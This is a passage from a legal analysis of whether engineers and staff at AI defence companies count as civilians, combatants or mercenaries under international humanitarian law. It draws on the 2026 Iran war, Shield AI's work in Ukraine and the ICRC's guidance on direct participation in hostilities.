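# Are the staff of AI defence companies mercenaries, contractors or civilians under international law?

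## Who are these workers, and why does their legal status matter?

Companies such as Palantir, Anduril and Shield AI supply armed forces with software and drones that depend on artificial intelligence (AI). Many of their employees never leave an ordinary office, but others accompany the products and work inside military headquarters or alongside drone crews in countries at war. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict and consists chiefly of the Geneva Conventions, their Protocols and custom. A worker's status under IHL determines whether the enemy may lawfully attack them, how it must treat them after capture, and whether its courts may punish them simply for having fought.

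The question became practical in the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026. On 1 March Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that a drone landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). On 31 March the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, named eighteen companies that it would treat as legitimate targets. It called American technology and AI companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). The list in TechRepublic's *Iran Threatens to Attack Apple, Google, and Other US Tech Firms* omits Amazon and has sixteen American firms, including Palantir, and two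 from the UAE, though press accounts often describe all eighteen as American.

The threat extended to people. The IRGC told the companies' employees to evacuate at once and warned residents within a kilometre to seek safety, as the legal scholar Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon reports in Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026).

Some attacks followed, though the record is incomplete. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, a strike reportedly damaged Amazon's Bahrain operations the day after the threat. ACLED (2026), which records conflict events, also lists a data centre in Bahrain among the places Iran hit in the week before the ceasefire of 8 April. The IRGC's navy claimed a strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April, but Dubai's media office called the reports fabricated, and FDD knew of no independent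 confirmation. A day later the IRGC threatened a site OpenAI was building in Abu Dhabi.

The ceasefire has been uneasy. In late June, after the two governments had reached an interim deal, Fortune (2026) still reported American airstrikes and Iranian drone attacks. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that on 30 November Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened US-linked data centres in the region if Washington ordered new strikes. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East* adds that the threat covers sites still under construction. Rezaei spoke of economic damage to American families, whereas the March statement had accused the companies of helping to kill.

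A target list made up of companies is at odds with the law on who is a party to a conflict and who may be attacked. A party to the conflict is a state or organised armed group that is fighting in it. The United States, Israel and Iran are parties to this conflict, but Palantir is not, however much its software matters to the campaign. The principle of distinction obliges every party to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Combatants are the members of a party's armed forces, except medical and religious staff. Everyone else is in principle a civilian, and a civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in hostilities, which means doing something closely tied to the fighting. This rule appears in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, and in customary law, which binds even states that never joined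 the Protocol.

A company is neither a combatant nor a civilian. Some of its buildings and servers may be military objectives, while each employee's status depends on who they are and what they do. Even if a data centre is a lawful target because an army runs its operations on it, the technicians inside do not become targets themselves. The attacker has to count them when weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

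### What company staff do near the fighting

A forward deployed engineer is a software company's employee who sets up and adapts the product at the customer's site, which here means a military unit or command. Palantir made the model well known. Hoijtink and van der Kist write in *Platforms on the Frontline* that Palantir's engineers train US Defense Department personnel and tailor the software to the department's needs. Drone companies send field engineers, who teach crews to fly the aircraft and adjust it to local conditions such as radio jamming. Some companies also have their own employees fly the aircraft for the military customer.

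The best-documented case is in Ukraine. Shield AI (2025), an American drone maker, announced in January 2025 that it had opened an office in Kyiv with engineers, technical specialists and "mission operations personnel", and had begun training Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces on its V-BAT surveillance drone. In April, Shield AI (2025) said these staff were working "side-by-side" with the Ukrainians on operator readiness and system integration. That same month, Russia fired two Shahed 136s into a Kyiv hangar where thirty of the company's employees had been doing research and development two weeks before, but nobody was hurt. Mathews (2025), who reviewed a photograph and video of the wreckage, reports in *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield* that the company's head of Ukrainian operations had already moved the team, worried by the attention the V-BAT was attracting.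 It is not known whether Russia was aiming at the staff, the drones or the building.

Shield AI's work in Ukraine had effects close to those of combat. On a test flight in 2024, a V-BAT drone found a Russian surface-to-air missile system and alerted the Ukrainians, who hit it with a rocket, according to Ukrainian documents cited by Mathews. The company is the only source for the figure of more than 200 Russian targets identified in 2025. Under nearly all its contracts with the US military, Shield AI operates the V-BATs itself as a contractor. It matters a good deal in law whether a soldier or an employee controls a flight like the one in 2024.

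There is less evidence for US commands. OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract on 27 February 2026, the day before the war began. OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it would have security-cleared, forward-deployed engineers "helping the government". The contract text, which became public through a lawsuit, is more specific. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), these engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region such as the Middle East. This permits OpenAI to send engineers to those commands but doesn't show that any went.

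Palantir's product is much better documented than where its staff work. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Palantir is the main software integrator of the Maven Smart System, which the United States used to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Maven puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with a yellow box, and human analysts check the labels. A user can then pick a target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result, all in the same program.

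NBC News and the Washington Post reported that Palantir's systems helped identify potential targets in Iran, but Völkerrechtsblog notes that both relied on unnamed sources. The head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has confirmed on the record that the command uses AI to sift data in the campaign. Keskin Kalyon infers from how Palantir generally works that its engineers may be close to such operations. Neither Keskin Kalyon's article nor the CSIS explainer says that a Palantir employee worked inside Central Command during the war.

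Palantir says that Maven "does not make lethal decisions" and that people choose and approve the targets. Louis Mosley, who runs the company's business in the UK and Europe, told the BBC that "there's always a human in the loop", as NDTV reported, and said that the military must remain responsible for using the output. The checking steps that CSIS describes are consistent with this account, but the account only addresses who decides to strike. An officer who makes every decision can still depend on intelligence from a civilian working alongside them, and that civilian's legal status is a separate question.

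### Five positions in law

The table sets out the positions a worker may occupy in a war between states. These positions can overlap. If a civilian who accompanies an army also takes a direct part in hostilities, both rows apply.

| Position | May the enemy attack the person? | Prisoner of war on capture? | May the captor prosecute the person merely for fighting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the armed forces (medical and religious staff apart) | Yes, at any time, until surrender, capture or incapacity | Yes | No, though it may prosecute war crimes |
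| Civilian | No | No; the rules on civilians apply | The person has not fought, and would have no immunity for doing so |
| Civilian accompanying the armed forces | No, unless and while taking a direct part | Yes, under Article 4A(4) of the Third Geneva Convention | Yes, if the person fights |
| Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | Yes, while the participation lasts | Not on the strength of the participation; only if Article 4A(4) or another category applies | Yes |
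| Mercenary | Yes, while taking a direct part | No right to it | Yes, and under some laws also for being a mercenary |

The last column shows who has combatant immunity, which means that a captor may not try a soldier for killing an enemy soldier in battle within the rules. A civilian who does the same may face an ordinary murder charge, even though taking part in the fighting is not in itself a war crime. The bottom row follows Article 47 of Additional Protocol I, for states bound by it, and covers only people who meet every condition of its narrow definition. In a war between a state and an armed group, nobody has a right to prisoner-of-war status or combatant immunity.

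Article 4A(4) fits embedded company staff most naturally. It covers people who accompany the armed forces without belonging to them, such as supply contractors, war correspondents and civilian members of military aircraft crews. The 1949 text does not mention software engineers, but the words "such as" leave the list open. The armed force must have authorised the person's presence and must issue an identity card as proof; a badge from the employer is not enough. An engineer whom Central Command has cleared to travel with a headquarters in the Gulf could qualify, but a colleague who maintains the same software from California would not, because that person does not accompany the armed force.

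The protection mainly helps after capture. An authorised engineer is still a civilian, so the enemy may not target them, but anyone working inside a headquarters could be killed in a lawful attack on it. The identity card also does not give the engineer the right to fight.

A contractor is someone paid under a contract instead of serving as a soldier or official. The word describes a commercial relation and is not one of the five legal positions. A contractor may be an ordinary civilian, an accompanying civilian, a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities or, in rare cases, a mercenary. The same holds for employees of a private military and security company (PMSC), a business that sells military or security services. Two people with identical contracts can have different positions if one writes documentation and the other flies a drone.

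### What a commission changes

A state can change a worker's legal status by enrolling them in its forces, and the US Army has done this with technology executives. In June 2025 it created Detachment 201, a unit of part-time senior advisers in the Army Reserve. The US Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) named the first four lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research head. Three more joined on 10 June 2026, from Cloudflare, the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures and the founding team of Facebook's AI research arm, according to the US Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). All may keep their civilian careers.

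Their duties are mostly advisory, but the Army does not treat the rank as honorary. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said in an interview in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) that members had embedded with units "in uniform, not in their civilian capacity". He called them "deployable assets" who might come under fire. American ethics law also requires the officers to stay out of any matter that involves their financial interests, but this does not affect their status in war.

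A Detachment 201 officer on duty with a unit in a war between states is a combatant. The enemy may attack the officer at any time, even when asleep or advising on munitions supply. If the enemy captures the officer, it must grant them prisoner-of-war status and may not prosecute them for lawful acts of war. A Palantir engineer working alongside the officer remains a civilian, even if the engineer's work is more dangerous.

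Part-time service complicates this. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities treats reservists who have left active duty and returned to civilian life as civilians. On that view, an executive is a combatant while serving with a division and a civilian after returning to the company. An enemy would struggle to tell which status applied on a given day, particularly when the executive's company supplies the division's software.

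### Four workers

Most of the hard cases involve people without a commission. Four hypothetical workers show how far their situations differ.

Worker A is a developer who improves a general AI model at a company's headquarters in the United States. The model has many civilian customers and is also used in military software, much as Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven through Palantir. A has no dealings with any military unit and does not know which operations use the model.

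Worker B is an American engineer inside a US command during the Iran campaign. B operates the targeting software and keeps it supplied with data, while officers select targets and approve strikes. B's country is a party to the conflict, and the command has authorised B's presence.

Worker C, also American, works for a drone company. C works alongside a Ukrainian unit, adjusting the company's drones and changing their software when Russian jamming defeats it. The job resembles the work Shield AI has described in Kyiv. The United States is not a party to the war between Russia and Ukraine, so C is a foreigner helping one side, and any authorisation under Article 4A(4) would have to come from Ukraine's forces.

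Worker D is a national of a state that is taking no part in the war. A company hires D for high pay to operate armed drones for one of the parties, and D selects the aim point and releases the weapon. If that party enrolled D in its armed forces, D would be a combatant like any other soldier, regardless of pay, but the company's contract alone does not make D a combatant.

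## When does their work count as taking a direct part in hostilities?

All four workers fall under Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I or the equivalent rule of customary law, which protect civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". No treaty defines the phrase. Governments long judged it case by case, an approach that Schmitt (2010), in *Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities*, described as close to "know it when you see it".

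Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, tried to replace instinct with fixed criteria. Nils Melzer was then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and the document gives the ICRC's own position after five meetings with outside experts, who did not agree on everything. It does not bind states, but Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues (2025), in *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations*, a report by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, note that courts have cited it and military manuals refer to it, though states still dispute parts of it.

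The criteria apply to specific acts, so a person's job title does little to determine whether they are taking a direct part in hostilities. An engineer may do so for an hour and be a protected civilian for the rest of the week. The same criteria apply to contractors as to other civilians, but Melzer asks for particular care in applying them to contractors because many work so close to the troops.

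### The three tests

An act must pass all three tests to count as direct participation.

To meet the threshold of harm, an act must be likely to damage the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that the law protects from attack. Military harm need not be physical, so wiretapping the enemy's high command or passing on tactical targeting information for an attack is enough. The harm also does not have to occur, so a civilian who shoots at a soldier and misses still meets the threshold. This requirement seldom rules out people who work on targeting software. Keskin Kalyon, writing in Völkerrechtsblog, treats the use of AI to generate and rank targets for strikes as sufficient.

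The direct causation test is harder to meet, because the Interpretive Guidance requires the act to bring about the harm in "one causal step". Work that only builds or maintains an army's capacity to fight does not qualify. This normally rules out weapons research, design and production, however much the army depends on them.

In modern operations, however, few participants cause any harm by themselves. The test therefore also covers an act that is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that directly causes the harm. In Melzer's example of a drone strike, the pilot, the person who marks the target with a laser, those who collect data, control the missile or relay orders, and the commander all take a direct part. So do people who identify targets, or who analyse tactical intelligence and send it to the attacking force.

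Physical distance does not decide the matter. A drone pilot on another continent takes a direct part, while a cook who feeds soldiers at the front does not. The Guidance draws the line within several kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Direct part in hostilities | Indirect support |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs | Loading them onto an aircraft for an attack, even if the crew will choose the target only in flight | Moving them from a factory to a storehouse for unspecified later use |
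| Ammunition | Driving it to an active firing position at the front | Driving it from a factory to a port |
| Training | Preparing people for a predetermined hostile act | General training of recruits |
| Improvised explosives | Planting or detonating a device | Buying the parts, or assembling and storing the device |
| Technical work | Operating a drone by remote control during a strike | Scientific research and weapons design |

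The remaining test, belligerent nexus, requires that the act be designed to support one party to the conflict by harming another. The test concerns the purpose of the act, not private motives, so an engineer who privately opposes the war can still meet it. Ignorance matters only in extreme cases, such as that of a driver who does not know that the truck contains a remote-controlled bomb. Technology staff may be closer to that situation than most people. Greipl and colleagues point out that people defending an electricity company's network may be unable to tell whether the intruder is a criminal gang or an enemy army.

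### The dispute over causation

Schmitt took part in the ICRC's meetings and became one of the sharpest critics of the outcome. He objects mainly to the requirement that an act cause harm in "one causal step". He writes that someone who gathers tactical intelligence on the battlefield is undeniably taking a direct part, even though others may have to combine that intelligence with other reports, analyse it and distribute it before anyone can act on it. Schmitt would stop counting steps and ask only whether the act is integral to the operation, including when a person acts alone.

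He would also count acts that strengthen one's own side, such as repairing a damaged runway so that aircraft can take off. This matters for engineers because much of their work improves their customer's performance without doing identifiable damage to the enemy.

Under the Guidance, the bomb-maker in the table, who only assembles a roadside bomb in a workshop, does not take a direct part in hostilities and so keeps protection from attack, even if someone else later plants the bomb. Schmitt finds this absurd, because the only chance to stop the bombing may come while the bomb is still in the workshop. The ICRC's experts disagreed on this point, and by his account nearly all those who had military experience or served governments at war agreed with him. Schmitt still considers a worker in a distant ammunition factory protected, because that worker does not know how, where or when the ammunition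 will be used.

He has also proposed a test of how critical the act is to the violence against the enemy. Keskin Kalyon reports in Völkerrechtsblog that he applied similar reasoning to the Iranian nuclear scientists whom Israel targeted in Operation Rising Lion in 2025, arguing that the significance of such scientists' work may make them direct participants. The majority view is that they are not direct participants unless they join a specific military operation.

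The Guidance rejects importance as the test of direct participation. An army cannot fight without money or food, but its bankers and farmers are not legitimate targets. Conversely, one of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part even if the others could have managed alone. Replying to his critics, Melzer warned that a looser approach would lead to "overly broad targeting policies, error, arbitrariness and abuse" (quoted in Völkerrechtsblog). Keskin Kalyon extends the warning to technology companies. If an army relied heavily on a firm's products, a test of importance could make any leading specialist at the firm a target.

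That objection is strong against the criticality test but much weaker against the "integral part" test, which still requires a link to particular operations. Under the "integral part" test, Schmitt and Melzer would agree about most software staff but disagree about people who prepare for attacks that are close at hand but not yet fixed. Even some of the ICRC's own experts wondered whether the most valuable weapons scientists, such as the nuclear experts of the Second World War, should keep their protection.

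The United States has not adopted the three tests. Under the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, the answer depends on all the circumstances of each case. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach 2017) examines the contrast between the two approaches. The American approach can reach far. The Navy's earlier handbook for commanders, published in 2007 and cited by Schmitt, allows them to treat voluntary human shields as taking a direct part or as contributing directly to the enemy's "warfighting/war-sustaining capability". In the ICRC's scheme, war-sustaining activity is a standard example of indirect support. The law is the same for both sides, so an enemy can also use a broad reading against the state that adopted it. Iran, for example, could apply the American standard to American engineers in the Gulf.

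Another group of experts wrote the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017) on how international law applies to cyber operations. They generally accepted the ICRC's three tests. But according to Mouratidi's *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies*, they could not agree under Rule 97 whether a person takes a direct part in hostilities by developing and supplying malware that will clearly be used in attacks, if the supplier does not know the precise target. Greipl and colleagues favour protection, comparing making and selling cyber tools to making and selling munitions. They would protect even employees who find software vulnerabilities that their company then shares with a party to the conflict.

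### One strike or a whole campaign?

In July 2026, Keskin Kalyon and Yiokasti Mouratidi, a doctoral candidate at the Swedish Defence University, separately considered how this law applies to the staff of military AI companies. Both think that most employees remain protected, but they differ in emphasis when discussing the engineers closest to operations.

Keskin Kalyon argues in Völkerrechtsblog that a Palantir engineer who helps to operate Maven, or the company's Gotham software, during the campaign against Iran may be taking a direct part in hostilities without knowing when the next strike will come or what it will hit. On this argument, the "predetermined operation" can be the American targeting campaign itself. Keskin Kalyon draws on Melzer, who argued in reply to his critics that a trainer can take a direct part without knowing precisely when or where the trainees will attack. Palantir's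 human resources staff and the engineers who build its general AI infrastructure stay protected. The article's conclusion is narrower than its example, since it mentions only people who operate such systems to provide real-time tactical intelligence for concrete operations.

Mouratidi starts from a narrow reading of direct causation and doubts that maintaining existing equipment would satisfy it. Even on a broader reading, only forward deployed engineers could plausibly qualify. But maintaining an AI system can change what it does. Armed forces currently use "frozen" models, which do not learn while in use, so people have to monitor their performance and retrain them as conditions change. Unlike a mechanic, who does not decide where a truck is driven, an engineer who retrains a targeting model may alter which objects it marks for an analyst's attention.

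The ICRC's Guidance supports part of each position. Its example of loading bombs shows that a person can take a direct part before anyone has picked the target, so an engineer's work can count even if the engineer doesn't know what the next strike will be. But the Guidance excludes preparation for a "general campaign of unspecified operations", which is hard to reconcile with treating the whole campaign against Iran as one predetermined operation. That treatment fits better with the view of Schmitt, who would include work that supports types of operation that are relatively imminent. The Guidance is better read as requiring the work to be tied to an identifiable operation, which may contain many strikes but must be more definite than the war effort of the coming months.

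Suppose worker B retrains Maven's image-recognition model during the campaign without knowing the next target. If officers plan to hunt mobile missile launchers the following night, and B works through the day so that the model can recognise the launchers under camouflage netting, B is probably taking a direct part, because the work closely resembles loading the bombs. If B instead carries out a scheduled update to stop the model's accuracy from declining, the work maintains capacity and B probably keeps civilian protection.

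The most likely case lies between these two. The model has begun to miss things, B corrects it, and officers will use its output within hours for strikes that nobody has yet planned. B's work would probably count as direct participation under Keskin Kalyon's campaign reading and Schmitt's imminence standard, but probably not under the ICRC's text. The Tallinn experts disagreed about malware, which suggests that specialists would disagree here too.

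### Applying the tests to the four workers

Worker A, who improves a general AI model in the United States, remains protected because the work resembles research and design and A has no link to any operation. Schmitt's ammunition worker, by contrast, makes something that is certain to be a weapon. Only a test based purely on the work's importance might count it as direct participation, and even then A's ignorance of the military use would make it difficult to show a belligerent nexus.

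Worker B, in the US command, is protected from attack during some tasks but not others. When B feeds drone video into the system for a planned strike, or runs the search that produces its list of targets, B is helping to identify targets and supply tactical intelligence. The officer's later approval does not change this, because in Melzer's drone example aircrews who only collect data take a direct part even though others make the decision. Greipl and colleagues suggest that information is close enough to an attack when it provides the main basis for choosing the target and there is a clear link in time between its delivery and the attack. Resetting passwords or repairing the map display for general use would not qualify.

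Whether worker C, beside the Ukrainian unit, takes a direct part depends on how specific the help is. Teaching crews to fly the drone is general training. Rewriting its software so that it can get through Russian jamming on that evening's mission is assistance with a specific operation, and probably counts. C's American nationality and the drone's lack of weapons make no difference. An employee who had controlled the 2024 flight on which a V-BAT found a Russian missile system for a Ukrainian rocket crew would have taken a direct part.

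If a colleague in the United States wrote the same software change and sent it over the internet, the causal link would be just as close. But the United States is not a party to that war, and a Russian attack there would also have to comply with the UN Charter's strict limits on force. Greipl and colleagues stress this separate body of law in such cases.

Worker D aims and releases weapons, which meets all three tests under any interpretation. D's pay and nationality don't affect this conclusion, though they matter to whether D is a mercenary, since direct participation is only one condition of that status.

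### Losing protection and regaining it

Civilians lose their protection for as long as the act lasts. That period includes preparations that form an integral part of the act, and travel to and from the place where it happens. Someone who works remotely has no such journey, so the period covers only the act and its preparation. Once B has finished work on a strike and turned to something unrelated, the enemy may no longer target B for it. Lawyers call this loss and return of protection the "revolving door". Schmitt records that Israel's Supreme Court held the whole rule to be customary law, rejecting the government's argument that the words "for such time" were not.

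Not every contractor regains protection from attack between hostile acts. According to Melzer, a state can make contractors part of its armed forces in practice, without formally enrolling them, by giving them a continuous combat function. This means a lasting role in preparing, carrying out or commanding hostile acts. D's contract would not have this effect by itself, but a standing assignment to fly armed drones under military command could. The enemy could then attack D at any time, as it could a soldier. The same might be true of B if supporting strikes were B's regular task rather than an occasional one. The ICRC's analysis covers only targeting, not whether a captor must treat such a person as a prisoner of war.

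An attacker will rarely know what an engineer is doing at a given moment. It must do everything feasible to find out, and if doubt remains it must presume that the person is protected. The Guidance does not require the certainty of a criminal trial. How sure the attacker must be depends on the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation and the harm that a mistake would cause. Iran, for example, may be unable to tell whether a Palantir employee at a keyboard in a Gulf headquarters is preparing a strike or fixing a login. The main legal flaw in threatening a company's staff as a group is that knowing a person's employer does not resolve this doubt.

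The headquarters remains a military objective even when every engineer inside is protected. The expected harm to them must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage, but harm to a few engineers would seldom outweigh the advantage of destroying a major command centre, and harm to any who are taking a direct part in hostilities is not counted. Greipl and colleagues advise states to keep civilians away from work close to the fighting where feasible and, if they intend to use them there, to bring them into the armed forces or at least tell them the risks.

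## Are they mercenaries under the treaties?

Worker D operates armed drones for high pay in a war that does not involve D's own country, which is roughly what most people mean by a mercenary. The treaty definition is much narrower. Under Article 47(2) of Additional Protocol I, whose text appears in the ICRC's *Art. 47 of Protocol I*, a mercenary is a person who:

- has joined through special recruitment, at home or abroad, in order to fight in an armed conflict;
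- does in fact take a direct part in the hostilities;
- acts essentially from a desire for private gain, and has a promise, from a party to the conflict or on its behalf, of pay substantially higher than that party's own combatants of similar rank and function receive;
- is neither a national of a party nor a resident of territory that a party controls;
- does not belong to a party's armed forces; and
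- is not on official duty as a member of the armed forces of a state outside the conflict.

The ICRC describes these conditions as cumulative, so a person who fails any one of them is not a mercenary.

The definition dates from a time when newly independent states, especially in Africa, feared hired foreign fighters. In *The evolving forms, trends and manifestations of mercenaries and mercenary-related activities* (2020), the UN Working Group on the use of mercenaries, a panel of five independent experts, concedes that the conditions are hard to meet and easy to evade. For example, a government can enrol a fighter in its army for a while or record their pay as an ordinary soldier's wage. Some states have reportedly offered recruits their nationality.

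### Recruitment and pay

Being recruited to fight and taking a direct part in hostilities are separate conditions, which matters for engineers. An engineer hired to maintain software who helps guide a single strike has taken a direct part but was not recruited to fight. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, foreign advisers and military technicians are not mercenaries, even if they came for the money, as long as they take no direct part.

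Some companies reject the mercenary label because, they say, they provide only defensive services. The UN Working Group answers that defending a military objective, such as a base, may count as direct participation in hostilities. An employee who runs counter-drone defences at an airbase under attack could therefore meet that condition. It is less clear whether the employer recruited the employee "to fight", because the treaty text does not define that phrase.

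The condition on pay has two parts, a motive and a promise, and a prosecutor would have to prove both. The Working Group calls the motive "entirely subjective and very difficult to prove" in *Trends and challenges in the financing of mercenaries and related actors* (2024). An engineer may volunteer to work in Kyiv because of a bonus, a belief in Ukraine's cause and curiosity about how the product performs. The engineer meets this part of the definition only if the bonus was the essential reason.

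High pay is supposed to be objective evidence of greed. The Working Group mentions a case in which recruits were offered three times the average salary for broadly equivalent state jobs. This comparison works badly for technology workers, because an American software engineer's ordinary salary may be many times what a Ukrainian drone technician earns. An engineer who would earn the same in California has not gone to the front for the money. A large bonus for the posting would be better evidence of that motive.

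The promise must also come from a party to the conflict or someone acting on its behalf, but company staff are usually promised their pay by an employer. If a defence ministry asks a company to find drone pilots and approves their rates, the company arguably makes the promise on the ministry's behalf. If the company sells a service at a fixed price and sets its own wages, the promise seems to be its own. The wording does not settle how closely the party must be involved. A strict reading would let a government avoid Article 47 by hiring fighters through a company, while a loose one would treat almost any military contractor's wages as promised by the state.

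Company shares are even harder to fit into the treaty definition. The employer typically grants them to staff across the company, and their value depends on investors. Shares may bear on motive, since an employee gains if success in a war raises the company's value, but they are difficult to see as compensation promised by a party to the conflict.

### The four workers

| Condition | A: developer in the US | B: American in a US command | C: American with a Ukrainian unit | D: hired drone operator |
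|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specially recruited to fight | No | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Takes a direct part | No | During some tasks | During some tasks | Yes |
| Seeks private gain and has a party's promise of much higher pay | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Neither national nor resident of a party | Not in a war involving the US | No | Yes, unless resident in Ukraine | Yes, if D also lives outside the parties' territory |
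| Outside the parties' armed forces | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless enrolled |
| Not sent by an outside state as a member of its forces | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Fails on recruitment and participation | Fails on nationality | Probably fails on recruitment | Could meet all six |

Nationality settles B's case. The United States is a party to the war with Iran, so no American in that war can be a mercenary under Article 47, whatever the person does or earns. Israelis are excluded for the same reason. A foreign engineer who lives in Virginia is also excluded, because the article rules out residents of a party's territory as well as its nationals. Neither rule would exclude a Canadian flown in from Toronto for the job, whose status would then depend on recruitment and pay.

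C meets the nationality condition, because the United States is not a party to the war between Russia and Ukraine. A long posting to a company's Kyiv office might make C a resident of Ukraine, but Article 47 does not set how long this takes. C's better argument is that the company hired C to adapt its drones, not to fight. That argument is strongest for an existing employee whom the company transfers to Ukraine. It would be much weaker for someone who answered an advertisement for staff to fly reconnaissance missions for Ukrainian artillery, who might have to rely on the pay condition instead.

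Of the four, only D could plausibly meet the whole definition. The company recruited D for this war, and D releases weapons in it. Meeting the rest of the definition would require proof that D acted essentially for money, that the pay far exceeded a comparable soldier's, and that the party, or someone acting on its behalf, promised that pay. Most of the evidence would be in the contract, and the UN Working Group points out that such agreements are normally confidential. D would also fall outside the definition by enlisting in the party's forces or acquiring its nationality.

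### What the label changes

Article 47 denies mercenaries the right to be combatants or prisoners of war, but it does not make being a mercenary a crime. It applies only in international armed conflicts, which include certain struggles for self-determination.

In a footnote, the UN Working Group calls the provision "effectively inconsequential", because Article 43 already reserves combatant status for members of the armed forces. This is correct about the right to fight, since D never had combatant immunity. Calling D a mercenary also doesn't change when the enemy may attack D.

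Article 47 could still matter after capture. If the party had authorised D to accompany its forces, D would otherwise be entitled to prisoner-of-war status. That article would remove the entitlement, leaving D with the Protocol's basic guarantees of humane treatment and a fair trial.

National criminal law may be a greater danger. Russia and France both punish mercenary activity, and the Working Group says their laws follow many of the treaty criteria. Since that is not all of the criteria, a national court could convict someone whom Article 47 does not cover. Russia reported eleven mercenary cases between 2017 and 2019, all involving Russian nationals who had taken part in the conflict in Ukraine. If Russian forces captured C, the wording of the Russian offence could matter more than C's failure to meet the treaty definition.

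In arms embargoes concerning Libya, the Central African Republic and South Sudan, the UN Security Council has banned the supply of "armed mercenary personnel" without defining the term. The Working Group reads the term broadly because the embargoes also cover technical assistance and the maintenance of weapons. A drone company that sent technicians to a force under such an embargo could breach it even if none of them was a mercenary.

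### The 1989 Convention and company managers

The International Convention against the Recruitment, Use, Financing and Training of Mercenaries, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1989, creates crimes. Article 1 repeats the conditions in Article 47 of Additional Protocol I, except that a person can be a mercenary without taking a direct part in hostilities. Mercenaries themselves commit an offence only when they take a direct part in hostilities or join in the organised violence covered by the Convention's second definition.

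That second definition applies outside armed conflict. It covers people recruited for a concerted act of violence meant to overthrow a government or otherwise undermine a state's constitutional order or territorial integrity. They must act essentially for significant private gain and in response to a promise or payment, but the definition does not require comparing their pay with a soldier's. The nationality condition also differs, excluding only nationals and residents of the state under attack. An American who joined a hired force to overthrow a foreign government could therefore qualify even if the United States had organised the plot, unless it had sent that person on official duty. For an engineer, the main obstacle would again be the purpose of recruitment, since the company must have recruited the engineer to take part in the violence and not merely to maintain its software.

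Article 2 matters more to managers because it makes recruiting, using, financing or training mercenaries an offence. The Convention also covers attempts and accomplices. If D meets the definition, the manager who hired D has committed the offence before D's first flight. A colleague who teaches D to operate the aircraft may also have trained a mercenary. The manager who posts C to Ukraine is in a different position, because Article 2 applies only if the person recruited is a mercenary.

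The treaties are harder to apply to a company than to an individual. The UN Working Group criticises the existing treaties for focusing on individuals and neglecting those who organise mercenary activity through a corporate structure. It exempts the African mercenary convention from this criticism, since groups and associations can also commit the crime under that convention. The convention requires a promise of payment, but the payment need not exceed a soldier's, which would make D's case easier to prove. It had 32 parties in 2020, all in Africa.

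The 1989 Convention has few parties of its own. In *Role of mercenaries, mercenary-related actors and private military and/or security companies* (2025), the Working Group counts 38, two more than in 2020, with no permanent member of the Security Council among them. Additional Protocol I had 174 parties in 2020. The five states most relevant here stand as follows:

| State | Additional Protocol I | 1989 Mercenary Convention |
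|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed but not ratified | Not a party |
| Israel | Not a party | Not a party |
| Iran | Signed but not ratified | Not a party |
| Russia | Party | Not a party |
| Ukraine | Party | Party |

Neither treaty therefore binds the United States, Israel or Iran in their war. Under a rule that the ICRC's study of customary law lists as customary, mercenaries have no right to combatant or prisoner-of-war status. That rule would apply to all three states, but the US government has said it does not regard Article 47 as customary.

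In the other war, the Protocol binds both Russia and Ukraine, while the 1989 Convention binds only Ukraine. If Ukraine hired D through a company on terms that met the definition, it would breach its commitment not to use mercenaries. It could avoid this by enrolling D in its armed forces.

Enforcement depends on national authorities. A party to the Convention must prosecute a suspect found on its territory or extradite them to another state with jurisdiction, but no international body supervises compliance. The International Criminal Court cannot try anyone simply for being or hiring a mercenary. An American manager of an American company faces little risk of prosecution under the Convention at home, but a greater risk when travelling to a country that has joined it.

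### The UN Working Group's wider terms

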